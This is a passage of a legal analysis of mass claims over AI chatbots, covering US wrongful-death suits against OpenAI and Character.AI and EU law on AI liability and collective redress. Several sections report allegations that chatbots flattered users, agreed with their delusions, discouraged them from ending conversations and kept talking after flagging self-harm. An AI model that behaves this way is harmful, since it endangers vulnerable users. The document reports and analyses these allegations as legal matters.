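### Defective designs and missing warnings

The families rely mainly on product liability, the law that lets someone injured by an exploding bottle sue its manufacturer. Under strict liability, they must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Most also claim negligence, which requires proof of carelessness.

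A product can have a defective design even if it works as its maker intended. In California a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits compared with a safer alternative. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that ChatGPT's design was defective because the chatbot remembered intimate details, imitated human empathy, agreed with whatever users felt and kept conversations going. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) published their petition with the court's order and warned readers that the petition is partisan. The petition's eight suits all concern GPT-4o from April 2025 onwards. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that month because it flattered users too much. The plaintiffs can cite this as evidence that a safer design was possible, although OpenAI withdrew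 only one update and kept offering the model.

Under a failure-to-warn claim, a company is liable if it did not warn users of a danger that it knew or could have known about and that they would not have recognised themselves. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. AEI's *Suicides Settlements and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* reports OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to crisis hotlines and people he trusted. These referrals help OpenAI show that it warned Adam himself, but they also show that the system detected the danger and continued the conversation. OpenAI did not warn his parents, who could have stepped in.

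Four of the suits also cite California's criminal ban on deliberately helping or encouraging someone to die by suicide. Breaking a safety law can count as negligence in itself. This claim looks harder to win, because the families would have to show that the company acted deliberately, even though its software wrote the messages.

### Is a chatbot's answer free speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from government restriction, including damages awards by courts. In 1988 a California appeals court relied on it to reject a suit by parents who blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment also barred all of Garcia's claims, because users have a right to receive what its chatbots write.

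Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed on 20 May 2025. She agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She also held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app, such as missing age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about ideas or expression. She dismissed only the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, and dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet, from the case.

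The settlement ended the case before Conway or an appeals court could decide the question on full evidence, and her ruling does not bind the California judges who will hear the claims against OpenAI. Stan (2026) writes in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* that courts have also rejected Section 230, which gives immunity for third-party content, as a defence for chatbots. Conway's ruling is weak support for that, because it addressed the First Amendment, not Section 230.

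Conway's distinction between design and expression will be difficult to apply to ChatGPT. An age check is plainly part of the design. ChatGPT's habit of agreeing with users is harder to classify, because it comes from training decisions but users see it only in the text the chatbot writes. If judges treat the habit as expression, the families lose their main complaint. Treating it as design could turn almost anything a chatbot writes into a design defect, because training shapes all of it.

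### Did the chatbot cause the death?

The families also have to prove that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as a person's own act and seldom held others liable for it unless they had a special responsibility for that person, as a hospital does for its patients.

OpenAI argues that Adam Raine had been at risk long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke its rules, which forbid using the chatbot for self-harm and require under-18s to have their parents' consent. In the 15-year-old's case, by contrast, the family's lawyers say there was no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. No court has yet tested their account.

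Deaths among users are, by themselves, weak evidence that a chatbot caused them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Some of them would have died even if they had never used a chatbot, and chatbot conversations may have helped others. A jury also can't observe what a particular teenager would have done without ChatGPT.

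The families have unusually good evidence of what happened, because the chat records preserve every message with its date. Experts can trace whether someone's thinking changed over the months and how the chatbot replied at each point. But the chatbot's words, which are the most directly connected to the death, are also the most likely to count as protected speech. The claim about the missing age check is the safest from a First Amendment defense, but its connection to the death is less direct.

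### One judge, but no class

These differences usually keep injury claims from meeting the predominance requirement of Rule 23, so courts seldom certify them as class actions. In 1997 the US Supreme Court rejected a class settlement for people exposed to asbestos, partly because their exposure and illnesses differed too much. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* points out that the Character.AI settlements resolved individual lawsuits, with no certified class and no fund that other users could claim from.

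On 13 October 2026, a day before the four individual injury suits were filed, a mother and her two children proposed a class action against OpenAI over its collection of children's data. Such a claim is easier to bring for a group than an injury claim because OpenAI presumably collected data from all the children in much the same way.

American courts handle injury lawsuits as mass torts rather than class actions. In multidistrict litigation, a panel of federal judges sends similar cases from across the country to one judge. That judge supervises the exchange of evidence and rules on disputes common to the cases. A case that has to go to trial returns to its original court.

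California has a similar system for its own courts, which includes the twelve ChatGPT suits. In Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), the judge found the cases suitable for coordination, which requires a common question of fact or law but not near-identical claims. The plaintiffs' lawyers had cited a decision in which a California appeals court favoured coordinating 600 breast implant cases even though the manufacturers, designs and injuries differed. OpenAI supported the request for coordination. Defending the same design before one judge is cheaper than doing so in four counties, and a single ruling on free speech could end many cases.

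Coordination also makes the cases affordable for the families. Their lawyers expect to question at least 20 company witnesses, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight suits. One family could hardly pay for that alone, but later families can reuse most of the evidence. The lawyers were already investigating dozens of further claims when they filed the petition in November 2025. As with Volkswagen's German customers, the sums at stake are large enough for the litigation to grow without an opt-out rule.

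### How the social media trials put a price on injuries

Lawsuits over social media addiction are several years ahead of those over chatbots, and some of the same lawyers bring both. According to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*, thousands of families, school districts, state attorneys general and Native American tribes have claims in a federal multidistrict litigation that began in 2022, while families' suits in California's state courts are before another judge. No court could try all these cases, so judges hold test trials, called bellwether trials, of a few. Each verdict binds only the parties to that case, but it gives both sides an idea of how juries view the evidence.

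In the first trial, in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman who had used Instagram and YouTube compulsively as a child blamed them for her depression and anxiety. TikTok and Snap settled with her before the trial. On 25 March 2026 the jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages and held Meta 70% responsible, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). Meta owes $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million, unless they succeed on appeal. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", an argument OpenAI will probably adapt. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports that before the next round of trials the two sides disputed whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes.

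One verdict is a poor guide to thousands of claims, especially as lawyers on both sides try to get favourable cases tried early. After several trials, the parties can estimate the value of a typical claim:

value of a claim = chance of winning × average award

Suppose claimants win 40% of the trials and winners receive $3 million on average. A typical claim is then worth $1.2 million before costs, and 3,000 claims are worth $3.6 billion. The companies can offer a total near that sum to avoid the trials.

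A settlement grid then divides the money. In 2007 the drug company Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion over heart attacks and strokes that patients blamed on its painkiller Vioxx, although it had won most of the trials. Claimants who proved their injury and their use of the drug received points for the severity of the injury and the length of use, with adjustments for age and other risks such as smoking. Each point was worth the same amount. With nearly 50,000 claimants, the average was about $100,000 before lawyers' fees. Merck could withdraw if fewer than 85% of eligible claimants joined, because it wanted to end the litigation.

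A settlement grid for chatbot cases could award points for a death, the user's age and the contents of the chat records. Earlier mental illness would be the hardest factor to score, because OpenAI would treat it as another cause of the harm, while the families would argue that it made the user more vulnerable to a badly designed chatbot. The Character.AI settlement amounts are not public, so they can't serve as a starting point.

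State governments can avoid much of this dispute. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users, more than 60 times the Los Angeles award. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. The states mainly accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe, so they can use deaths as examples without having to prove the cause of each one, as a family must.

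### What the companies changed, and when

The table lists the main safety changes for minors alongside surrounding events. It also includes the removal of GPT-4o, which affected adults too.

| Date | Change | Events around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Character.AI announces stricter limits for minors and reminders after an hour's use | Garcia sues the same day |
| 12 December 2024 | Character.AI presents a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls | Texas parents sue on 9 December |
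| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls, which it introduces on 29 September | The Raines sue the same day |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI announces that it will estimate users' ages and apply stricter rules to minors | The FTC demands information from seven companies on 11 September; Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testify in the Senate on the 16th |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November | Three suits in mid-September; California passes a law on companion chatbots on 13 October |
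| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating ages | The California law takes effect on 1 January |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | A judge groups twelve suits on 3 February |

xAI restricted Grok before the first class action, but here the suits came first. The timing makes it likely that the lawsuits hastened the changes, even though no company designs a parental control in a day. OpenAI and Character.AI must have been working on some of these measures already. The lawsuits also can't be separated from bad press, because the complaints supplied the chat records that newspapers quoted.

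Of Character.AI's changes, the ban on open-ended chats for minors hurt its business most, since teenagers were an important part of its audience. The ban came a year after Garcia sued and five months after she won the ruling on free speech. The company's announcement mentioned news reports and questions from regulators, but not the lawsuits. That omission is weak evidence that the lawsuits played no part, as was Meta's silence about its face recognition lawsuit. Character.AI's earlier measures apparently did not work well. Kentucky's attorney general sued the company in early 2026, and *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that the complaint describes harmful conversations from 2025, after the first two rounds of changes, some allegedly with children. Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, but a brief test by one journalist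 can't rule it out.

OpenAI said it removed GPT-4o because only about 0.1% of daily users still used it. GPT-4o is also the model at issue in the first eight suits, and removing it limits future claims. Most of the other changes protect only minors, but six of those eight suits concern adults.

The California law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind minors every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can claim their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher. A missing reminder would be the same violation for every minor, so a claim over missing reminders might suit a class action far better than a claim over a death. New York has also required a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts since November 2025, but leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

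### What a family in Europe can claim

Europe has had similar deaths. In 2023 a Belgian widow told the newspaper *La Libre* that her husband had taken his own life after talking with a chatbot in the app Chai for six weeks. She is not publicly known to have sued. European courts rarely publish complaints, so a family there could well be suing without public attention. The closest well-known parallel is a case that seven families brought against TikTok in France in November 2024 over videos about suicide and self-harm. Two of their children had died.

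Italy's data protection authority acted before these lawsuits were filed. In February 2023 it ordered the developer of Replika, a companion chatbot, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to minors. In 2025 it fined the developer €5 million.

A German family can already sue for negligence. As in the United States, it would have to prove that the chatbot caused the death, but it would receive far less money if it won. Parents could recover funeral costs, a bereavement payment that courts usually set at around €10,000, and any compensation their child could have claimed for suffering before the death. German courts do not award punitive damages, and parents who lose pay the company's legal costs. Strict liability is uncertain because the German product liability act defines a product as a movable object or electricity. The new EU product liability rules expressly include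 software, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

A redress action would be of little use, since claims over deaths with different histories would hardly meet the similarity requirement. An association could still seek an injunction over missing safeguards without proving that their absence caused a particular death.

These differences give families abroad a reason to sue in the United States. Allan Brooks, one of the plaintiffs in the first eight suits against OpenAI, is Canadian. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports a June lawsuit by a mother who is also Canadian.

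## The EU AI Act and the new product liability rules as grounds for mass claims

European families who blame a chatbot for a death have had little to rely on beyond ordinary negligence law, but two EU laws now give claimants more. Since 27 July 2026, qualified entities have been able to bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, on defective products, treats software as a product and makes defects easier to prove, but it covers only products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The AI Act is mainly useful for injunctions, while the product liability rules offer a better chance of compensation.

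### The AI Act joins the list

Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act to the list of EU laws over which qualified entities can sue. The European Union's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 27 July. Matheson's *The Representative Actions Directive and the rise of artificial intelligence*, a law firm's guide, gives the original date. SOMI cited the AI Act against TikTok and X in February 2025, almost 18 months before it could have relied on Article 110.

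The amending regulation mainly gave companies more time. The Act's most demanding duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. Their developers must manage risks, check training data and arrange human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026 or August 2027, but according to *KI-Omnibus* (2026), an overview by the German law firm SZA, important technical standards were still missing. The table shows when the main duties apply.

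| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| No harmful manipulation or exploitation of vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 |
| Documentation and copyright policy for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Chatbots must tell people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| No systems that make intimate images without consent, or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
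| High-risk systems in fields such as credit, employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

An association can therefore do little about a discriminatory credit-scoring system under the AI Act before December 2027. Even then, the high-risk duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This rewards developers who launch before the deadline and do not significantly change the design.

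The AI Act's newest ban would have helped Offlimits in its case over Grok's undressing images. The English text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids providers to offer a system whose purpose is to make such images, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly makes them if the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An association would still have to argue about whether the safeguards work, as Offlimits did, but it would no longer have to rely on rules written for other purposes.

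Other duties are less useful in court. Article 5 bans manipulation only if it materially distorts people's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI is much easier to check, but SZA considers it unsettled whether this duty covers chatbots already on the market before August 2026. A qualified entity can also sue only over breaches that harm or could harm consumers' collective interests. Incomplete technical documentation would rarely meet that test, because developers write it mainly for regulators.

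### Harm to groups that nobody can list

The AI Act does not itself create a right to damages. A qualified entity that wants compensation must base its claim on contract law, tort law or another EU law, and then show which consumers lost what.

Legal scholars see a gap in compensation for groups that an AI system singles out. For example, a lender's model might offer worse terms to people who shop at night and move house often because it predicts that they are less likely to repay. These borrowers don't know each other or that the group exists. The AI Act repeatedly refers to risks to "groups of persons", so it recognises that a system can harm such a group, but the laws that provide compensation are built around individuals. The GDPR protects people whom the data identifies, and the Directive on representative actions protects consumers. The borrowers may be able to stop the practice through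 an association, but they have no realistic way of getting compensation.

One objection is that the group does not stay anonymous, because once the lender applies its model to a particular borrower, it processes that person's data and the GDPR applies. The scholars reply that the law then deals with a series of individual grievances and not with the collective harm. They are right, but in the lender's case the more practical obstacle is getting information. The lender's records show exactly who received worse terms, and the Directive on representative actions already lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. The gap is harder to close where a model affects people without leaving any record of them, for instance by steering certain kinds of readers towards gambling advertisements on a website they visit without an account.

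Another part of the gap arises because many high-risk uses affect people who are not consumers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and migration among the high-risk fields. A job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring system cannot benefit from a representative action for consumers, and a consumer association cannot bring one against the police, because they are not traders.

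The reforms that scholars propose include:

- **Opt-out by default.** This would help most with small losses, but including people outside the court's country would require a change to the Directive.
- **Easier proof of support.** Foundations could rely on anonymous clicks. The Dutch Supreme Court went the other way in July 2026, in the case against Oracle and Salesforce.
- **Categories of victims.** Courts could set different amounts for groups with different losses, as Dutch law allows.
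- **A right to represent groups under the AI Act.** Organisations could act for people affected by high-risk systems, at least to obtain injunctions and changes to the system.
- **Priority for complaints.** Regulators would deal first with complaints from organisations that defend groups.
- **Standing beyond consumers.** Trade unions or civil rights organisations could sue for workers and others.

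The last proposal would make the biggest difference, because without it no one can bring a collective claim over some of the Act's most important duties. Grouping victims into categories could help in Germany, where claims for privacy damages have failed because of the similarity requirement. But procedural reform can't get people compensation for losses that the underlying law doesn't recognise. For example, victims of a discriminatory model need a right to damages for discrimination before anyone can claim damages on their behalf.

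### Germany left the AI Act off its list

In Germany, § 2(2) of the UKlaG lists the consumer protection laws that associations can enforce through injunctions. The federation of consumer organisations, vzbv (2025), asked lawmakers to add the AI Act to that list. Blinn (2026) repeated the request for the federation in *Verbraucher:innen bei KI-Aufsicht berücksichtigen!*, before a Bundestag hearing in March. He drafted the entry, number 58, and argued that Germany had included the rest of the EU list in the UKlaG and had no reason to treat the AI Act differently.

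The Bundestag did not follow him. The implementing law of 22 July 2026, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt as *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), amends the acts on whistleblowers, social benefits and financial supervision, but not the UKlaG. The law now expressly protects employees who report breaches of the AI Act, but associations that want to sue over the same breaches have no express entry in the UKlaG to rely on. Lawmakers did accept another of the federation's requests by requiring the regulator's complaints system to be easy to use.

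Associations can probably sue anyway, for three reasons:

1. The list is not exhaustive. In the older version reproduced by Stanford Law School (2020), it opens with "insbesondere", meaning "in particular", and the 2023 reform lengthened the list without closing it. Any rule that serves to protect consumers can qualify. The bans on manipulation and the duty to identify chatbots fit that description well, and German courts must interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as they can.
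2. Unfair competition law offers a second route. The statute reproduced by KIV Ruhrgebiet treats a breach of certain legal rules as unfair conduct, and consumer associations have their own claim to an injunction under that law, as vzbv's *Recht durchsetzen Verbraucher stärken* explains. The rule must be meant to regulate how companies behave in the market.
3. The omission does not affect claims for money. The opening section of the VDuG, reproduced in Haufe's *§§ 1*, covers disputes between many consumers and a business without listing particular statutes.

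The omission therefore creates uncertainty for associations more than it takes away their rights. A developer can contest an association's standing before the court examines the developer's conduct, and the court has to decide for each duty whether it protects consumers. Even a few weeks of argument over these questions can matter in urgent proceedings. In Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, the law firm Matheson already counts the AI Act among the possible grounds for a representative action. The country's three qualified entities are the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Digital Rights Ireland and noyb, all of which work on privacy.

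The associations matter more because German regulators have limited means and jurisdiction. According to Blinn, an early draft gave the Federal Network Agency 129 posts for supervising AI, and the government's bill cut this to 43. The European Commission's AI Office is usually in charge of chatbots whose developer also built the underlying model, such as ChatGPT. When national authorities ask it to act, it has four months to tell them whether it will, according to the recitals on EUR-Lex. An association can go to a German court without waiting for that answer.

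The AI Office has much stronger sanctions, however. To enforce its decisions, it can demand up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a developer with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, that would be up to €5 million a day, while the maximum for each breach of a German injunction is €250,000. The money goes to the EU budget, not to users.

### Software as a product

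Lawyers have long disputed whether the EU's old strict product liability rules, which date from 1985, cover software that people use online. Directive 2024/2853 settles the question by including software in its definition of a product, however the company supplies it. It exempts free and open-source software that nobody develops or supplies commercially.

An update that substantially modifies a product counts as creating a new one, so a developer can't avoid the new rules indefinitely by keeping an old product name. Replacing the underlying model would probably be a substantial modification, while correcting a minor error would not.

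The Directive limits the kinds of harm that count:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
- damage to property, except property used only for work and the defective product itself;
- destruction or corruption of data that people do not use professionally.

Someone who qualifies for compensation under the new product liability rules can claim the resulting financial losses, such as treatment costs and lost wages. Payments for pain and suffering depend on national law. Privacy violations, discrimination and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim on their own. An investor who loses savings on a chatbot's bad advice therefore cannot claim compensation under these rules, and neither can Facebook users whose posts Meta used to train its models.

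The new Directive does not allow caps on total liability, which could matter a great deal for mass claims. The German act of 1989, by contrast, limits the total for personal injuries from identical products with the same defect to €85 million, however many people are hurt. The Directive also makes other companies liable when the manufacturer is outside the EU, starting with the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative. A claimant might therefore not have to collect a judgment against an American developer in the United States.

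Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law. If a country is late, claimants there can't rely on the Directive directly against a private company. They would have to persuade a judge to interpret the old law in line with the new rules, which is difficult if that law defines a product as a physical object.

### Easier proof, but not for every question

Under the Directive, claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but those who present enough facts to make their claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. For a chatbot, the evidence might include safety tests, internal warnings and records of how often users reported distress. European claimants have rarely had access to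 such material, which American lawyers routinely obtain.

The Directive also tells courts when to presume what the claimant would otherwise have to prove:

| Courts presume | If |
|---|---|
| a defect | the company does not disclose the evidence as ordered |
| a defect | the product breaches mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| a defect | an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage |
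| causation | the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect |
| a defect, causation or both | technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that they are likely |

The company can rebut each presumption. It can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. After the lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI, a chatbot developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have known about the danger to vulnerable users.

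The second row shows how the two laws connect. If a high-risk system breaches the AI Act's safety requirements, its victims may not have to prove separately that it was defective. The EU has postponed those requirements, which also delays this advantage for injured people. People harmed by most general chatbots would not have the advantage anyway, because those chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act. It is debatable whether the Act's ban on manipulation counts as a safety requirement.

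Another obstacle for claimants is that the new Directive covers software but not information. In 2021 the European Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the error did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot developer will compare its answers to the newspaper's advice, much as Character Technologies compared its chatbot's answers to protected speech. The comparison is weak where the complaint concerns features such as memory or a tendency to agree with delusions, because a newspaper doesn't adapt its advice to the reader's state of mind.

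### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 as a companion law for claims that require proof of fault. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. It would also have added the directive to the list of laws that qualified entities can enforce.

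In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement. The withdrawal hardly affects people with physical or psychological injuries, since the product liability rules offer them similar help without requiring fault, but it does affect people who suffer discrimination or purely financial losses. The borrowers in the earlier example have to use national law, and they often have to prove what went on inside a system they have never seen. The withdrawal leaves the largest gap for cases like theirs, because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems are meant to prevent this kind of loss.

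### A chatbot that makes some of its users ill

A hypothetical case shows how far these rules would support a representative action. A company launches a companion chatbot in Germany in January 2027. It remembers what users confide, agrees with almost everything they say and discourages them from ending conversations. Two million adults use it for a year, and some develop depression or psychosis.

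An association could act before the number of patients was known. If the chatbot doesn't make clear that it is an AI, an injunction should be straightforward once a court accepts that the disclosure rule protects consumers. An injunction over manipulation would be harder to obtain, because the association would have to show that the design distorts users' decisions and is likely to cause significant harm. Either injunction would protect all two million users.

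The association would use the product liability rules to claim compensation. Depression and psychosis are medically recognised illnesses, so users with a diagnosis qualify, but merely feeling worse is not enough. The answer to whether the chatbot is defective is the same for every user. The association could ask for the company's internal tests. If the company refused to hand them over despite a court order, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective.

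Causation is the main difficulty. Suppose that 5% of these adults would have developed depression that year without the chatbot, and that 5.5% actually did. That makes 110,000 patients, of whom the chatbot made 10,000 ill. Nobody can tell from the diagnosis who those 10,000 are. The chance that the chatbot caused a particular patient's illness is roughly

(*R* − 1) ÷ *R*

where *R* is the users' risk divided by the risk without the chatbot. Here *R* is 1.1, so the chance is about 9%. It exceeds 50% only if the chatbot more than doubles the risk.

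Psychosis is much rarer than depression, so the same calculation can give a different result. If one adult in 10,000 would have developed it anyway and three in 10,000 users did, the chatbot caused about 400 of the 600 cases. *R* is 3, and the chance that the chatbot caused a given patient's psychosis is 67%. A court that takes "likely" to mean more likely than not could presume causation for all 600 patients. For the depressed users, it would first have to look at each person's chats and medical history.

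| | Depression | Psychosis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients among the users | 110,000 | 600 |
| Cases caused by the chatbot | 10,000 | 400 |
| Chance that it caused a particular case | 9% | 67% |

This difference is decisive in a German redress action because of the similarity requirement. A diagnosis and an account record are standard documents, which the Bavarian court accepted as proof in its Amazon Prime judgment, but the depressed users would also need individual evidence of causation and would therefore fail the requirement. For the users with psychosis, the association could argue that the presumption settles causation for the group, and that the company's attempts to rebut it for particular patients are individual objections, which the Bavarian court allows companies to raise later. No court has ruled on that argument, and the company would reply that a patient's earlier illness is central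 to the claim.

The amount of damages would be the next obstacle, since one patient may recover in weeks and another may never work again. The association could limit its claim to treatment costs, which invoices prove, and leave pain and suffering to individual lawsuits. It could also use a model declaratory action to settle only whether the chatbot was defective and whether it can cause psychosis, which would make the patients' own lawsuits easier. A Dutch court could set damages for categories of patients, for instance by length of hospital stay.

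Some patients would not come forward under any of these procedures, because they are too ill or don't want the developer to learn of their diagnosis. If all 600 patients with psychosis came forward and each received €50,000, the developer would pay €30 million, including €10 million to people whose psychosis the chatbot had not caused. If the 10,000 cases of depression that the chatbot caused were valued at €10,000 each, the harm would be €100 million, and no German collective procedure would be likely to make the developer pay for it.

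## Where claims are filed and where products are withheld

A chatbot that makes people ill in Germany will probably make people ill in France and the Netherlands too. The organisations that represent them can then choose among courts with very different rules. Choosing a court because its rules favour the claimant is called forum shopping. Companies can also choose which subsidiary signs the contract with users, whether disputes go to private arbitration, and which countries get a product. Using these choices to keep stricter rules away from part of the business is called regulatory arbitrage.

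### Which European court can hear a claim

The Brussels Ia Regulation determines which EU country's courts may hear a dispute that crosses borders. A claimant can normally sue a company in the country where it has its seat. In some disputes the claimant has an alternative:

- **Contracts:** the court at the place where the company had to perform the contract.
- **Unlawful acts:** the court where the harmful event happened, or where the damage occurred.
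- **Consumer contracts:** the consumer's home court, even if the company is outside the EU, as long as it directs its business to that country.

The consumer rule would suit mass claims best, but organisations can't use it. The European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) No 1215/2012* (2025) explains that the EU's Court of Justice reserves it for individual consumers. Max Schrems, the founder of noyb, tried to avoid this limit by suing Facebook in Vienna over claims that other users had assigned to him. The Court let him bring only his own claim there.

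Consumer organisations therefore have to rely mostly on the rule about unlawful acts, and courts locate the damage separately for each person. In an Austrian association's case against Volkswagen, the Court held that the damage occurred in the country where the owner had bought the car. An association representing buyers in ten countries has to sue in all ten, or in the country where the company has its seat.

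For most large AI developers that country is Ireland. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and X all serve users in the EU through Irish companies. A single claim for all of Europe's users would usually belong in Dublin, and Ireland prohibits outside investors from financing lawsuits. The companies benefit from this, but their choice of Ireland is poor evidence that they wanted to avoid mass claims, because they had other reasons to settle there, including taxes, the English language and a single data protection regulator.

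Under Brussels Ia, national law mostly determines whether a court has jurisdiction over a defendant outside the EU, and these laws vary widely. A claimant also can't use the regulation's rule for suing several companies together if one of them has its seat outside the EU. When Offlimits sued xAI and X's Irish company over Grok, the Dutch judge therefore had to decide jurisdiction over each company separately.

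### The Dutch action against Apple

The Court of Justice made national claims easier on 2 December 2025, in case C-34/24. Two Dutch foundations accuse Apple of abusing its market power by taking a commission of 15% or 30% on apps sold in its App Store. They are suing on behalf of everyone who bought such apps in the Dutch version of the store. Apple argued that nothing harmful had happened in the Netherlands, and that even if it had, the Amsterdam court could hear only the claims of people who bought their apps in Amsterdam.

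That second argument could have forced the foundations to divide one case among all eleven Dutch district courts and find out where millions of people were when they made their purchases. The Court of Justice of the EU's *The Netherlands courts have jurisdiction to hear a representative action* (2025), a press release on the judgment, explains why the judges rejected the argument. Apple designed the store for the Dutch market, offers it in Dutch and directs people with a Dutch Apple ID to it. The judges treated the store as a virtual space that covers the whole country, so the damage occurs there wherever the buyer is. Any Dutch court with the power to hear such cases can therefore decide the claims of all the buyers. The Court reasoned that Apple could have predicted this because it had aimed the store at the Netherlands.

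The ruling would help people who bought an AI subscription through a national app store. It is less clear how it applies to a free chatbot that runs on the same website everywhere, because there is no Dutch shop or purchase. A foundation would need other evidence that the developer targeted the Netherlands. It may not need the ruling for claims over misuse of personal data, since the GDPR lets people sue in the country where they live.

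The ruling also applies only in Germany, because German users buy in the German store. The Commission's 2025 report acknowledges that claimants "would have to turn to more than one court" in most collective cases, which adds to their costs and can lead to contradictory judgments. BEUC's *Upgrading EU Private International Law for effective collective redress* (2025) calls the current rules a barrier to cross-border actions.

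The European Commission is reviewing the Regulation. Its *Review of EU rules on jurisdiction and the recognition and enforcement* (2026), published on 1 September, sets out three options: leave the rules alone, clarify them, or add substantial reforms. Only the third includes special rules for collective redress and for defendants outside the EU. The public consultation ended on 24 November, and the Commission plans to make a proposal in the last quarter of 2027. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree, so new rules are unlikely to apply before the end of the decade. They would probably not create an American-style class action for Europe, because the Directive on representative actions would still require consumers outside the court's country to opt in.

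### Why claimants like the Netherlands and Portugal

The Netherlands and Portugal allow opt-out claims for damages, and the Dutch WAMCA covers almost any kind of loss. In Portugal, associations and individual citizens can bring a "popular action" for everyone affected, and they pay little or nothing in court fees.

In its 2026 guide for companies, *AI x Dispute Resolution*, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects claims over AI to grow in such "hot spot" countries. According to BEUC, a May 2026 paper by Mark Leiser similarly finds that national differences over opt-out, funding and damages for distress influence where organisations file GDPR claims. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank whose members include large technology companies, co-published the paper, but it calls for adjusting collective redress rather than abolishing it.

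The Dutch system is slow, despite its advantages for claimants. Courts of first instance take 554 days on average to decide admissibility, and appeals take additional time. The Privacy Collective sued Oracle and Salesforce in August 2020, and almost six years later the Dutch Supreme Court was still considering whether the organization may represent internet users.

BEUC lists eleven European countries that have a separate admissibility stage, including Germany and Belgium, and eleven that do not, including Austria and Sweden. In Slovenia, a court dismissed a claim against a bank at this stage after almost four years. Latvian judges have ten days to decide whether to accept a claim. Claimants generally file elsewhere, so the size of an opt-out group evidently matters more to them than speed.

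The official evaluation of the WAMCA, *Vijf jaar WAMCA* (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), helps show how attractive the Netherlands is as a place to file. It covers all 95 collective actions registered from January 2020 to April 2025. Of these, 71 were full lawsuits and 25 were urgent proceedings, with one case counted as both. Only ten claims under the ordinary rules, which apply to damages, had passed the admissibility stage, and no court had made a final award of damages. The researchers knew of only two settlements, both reached before the admissibility decision.

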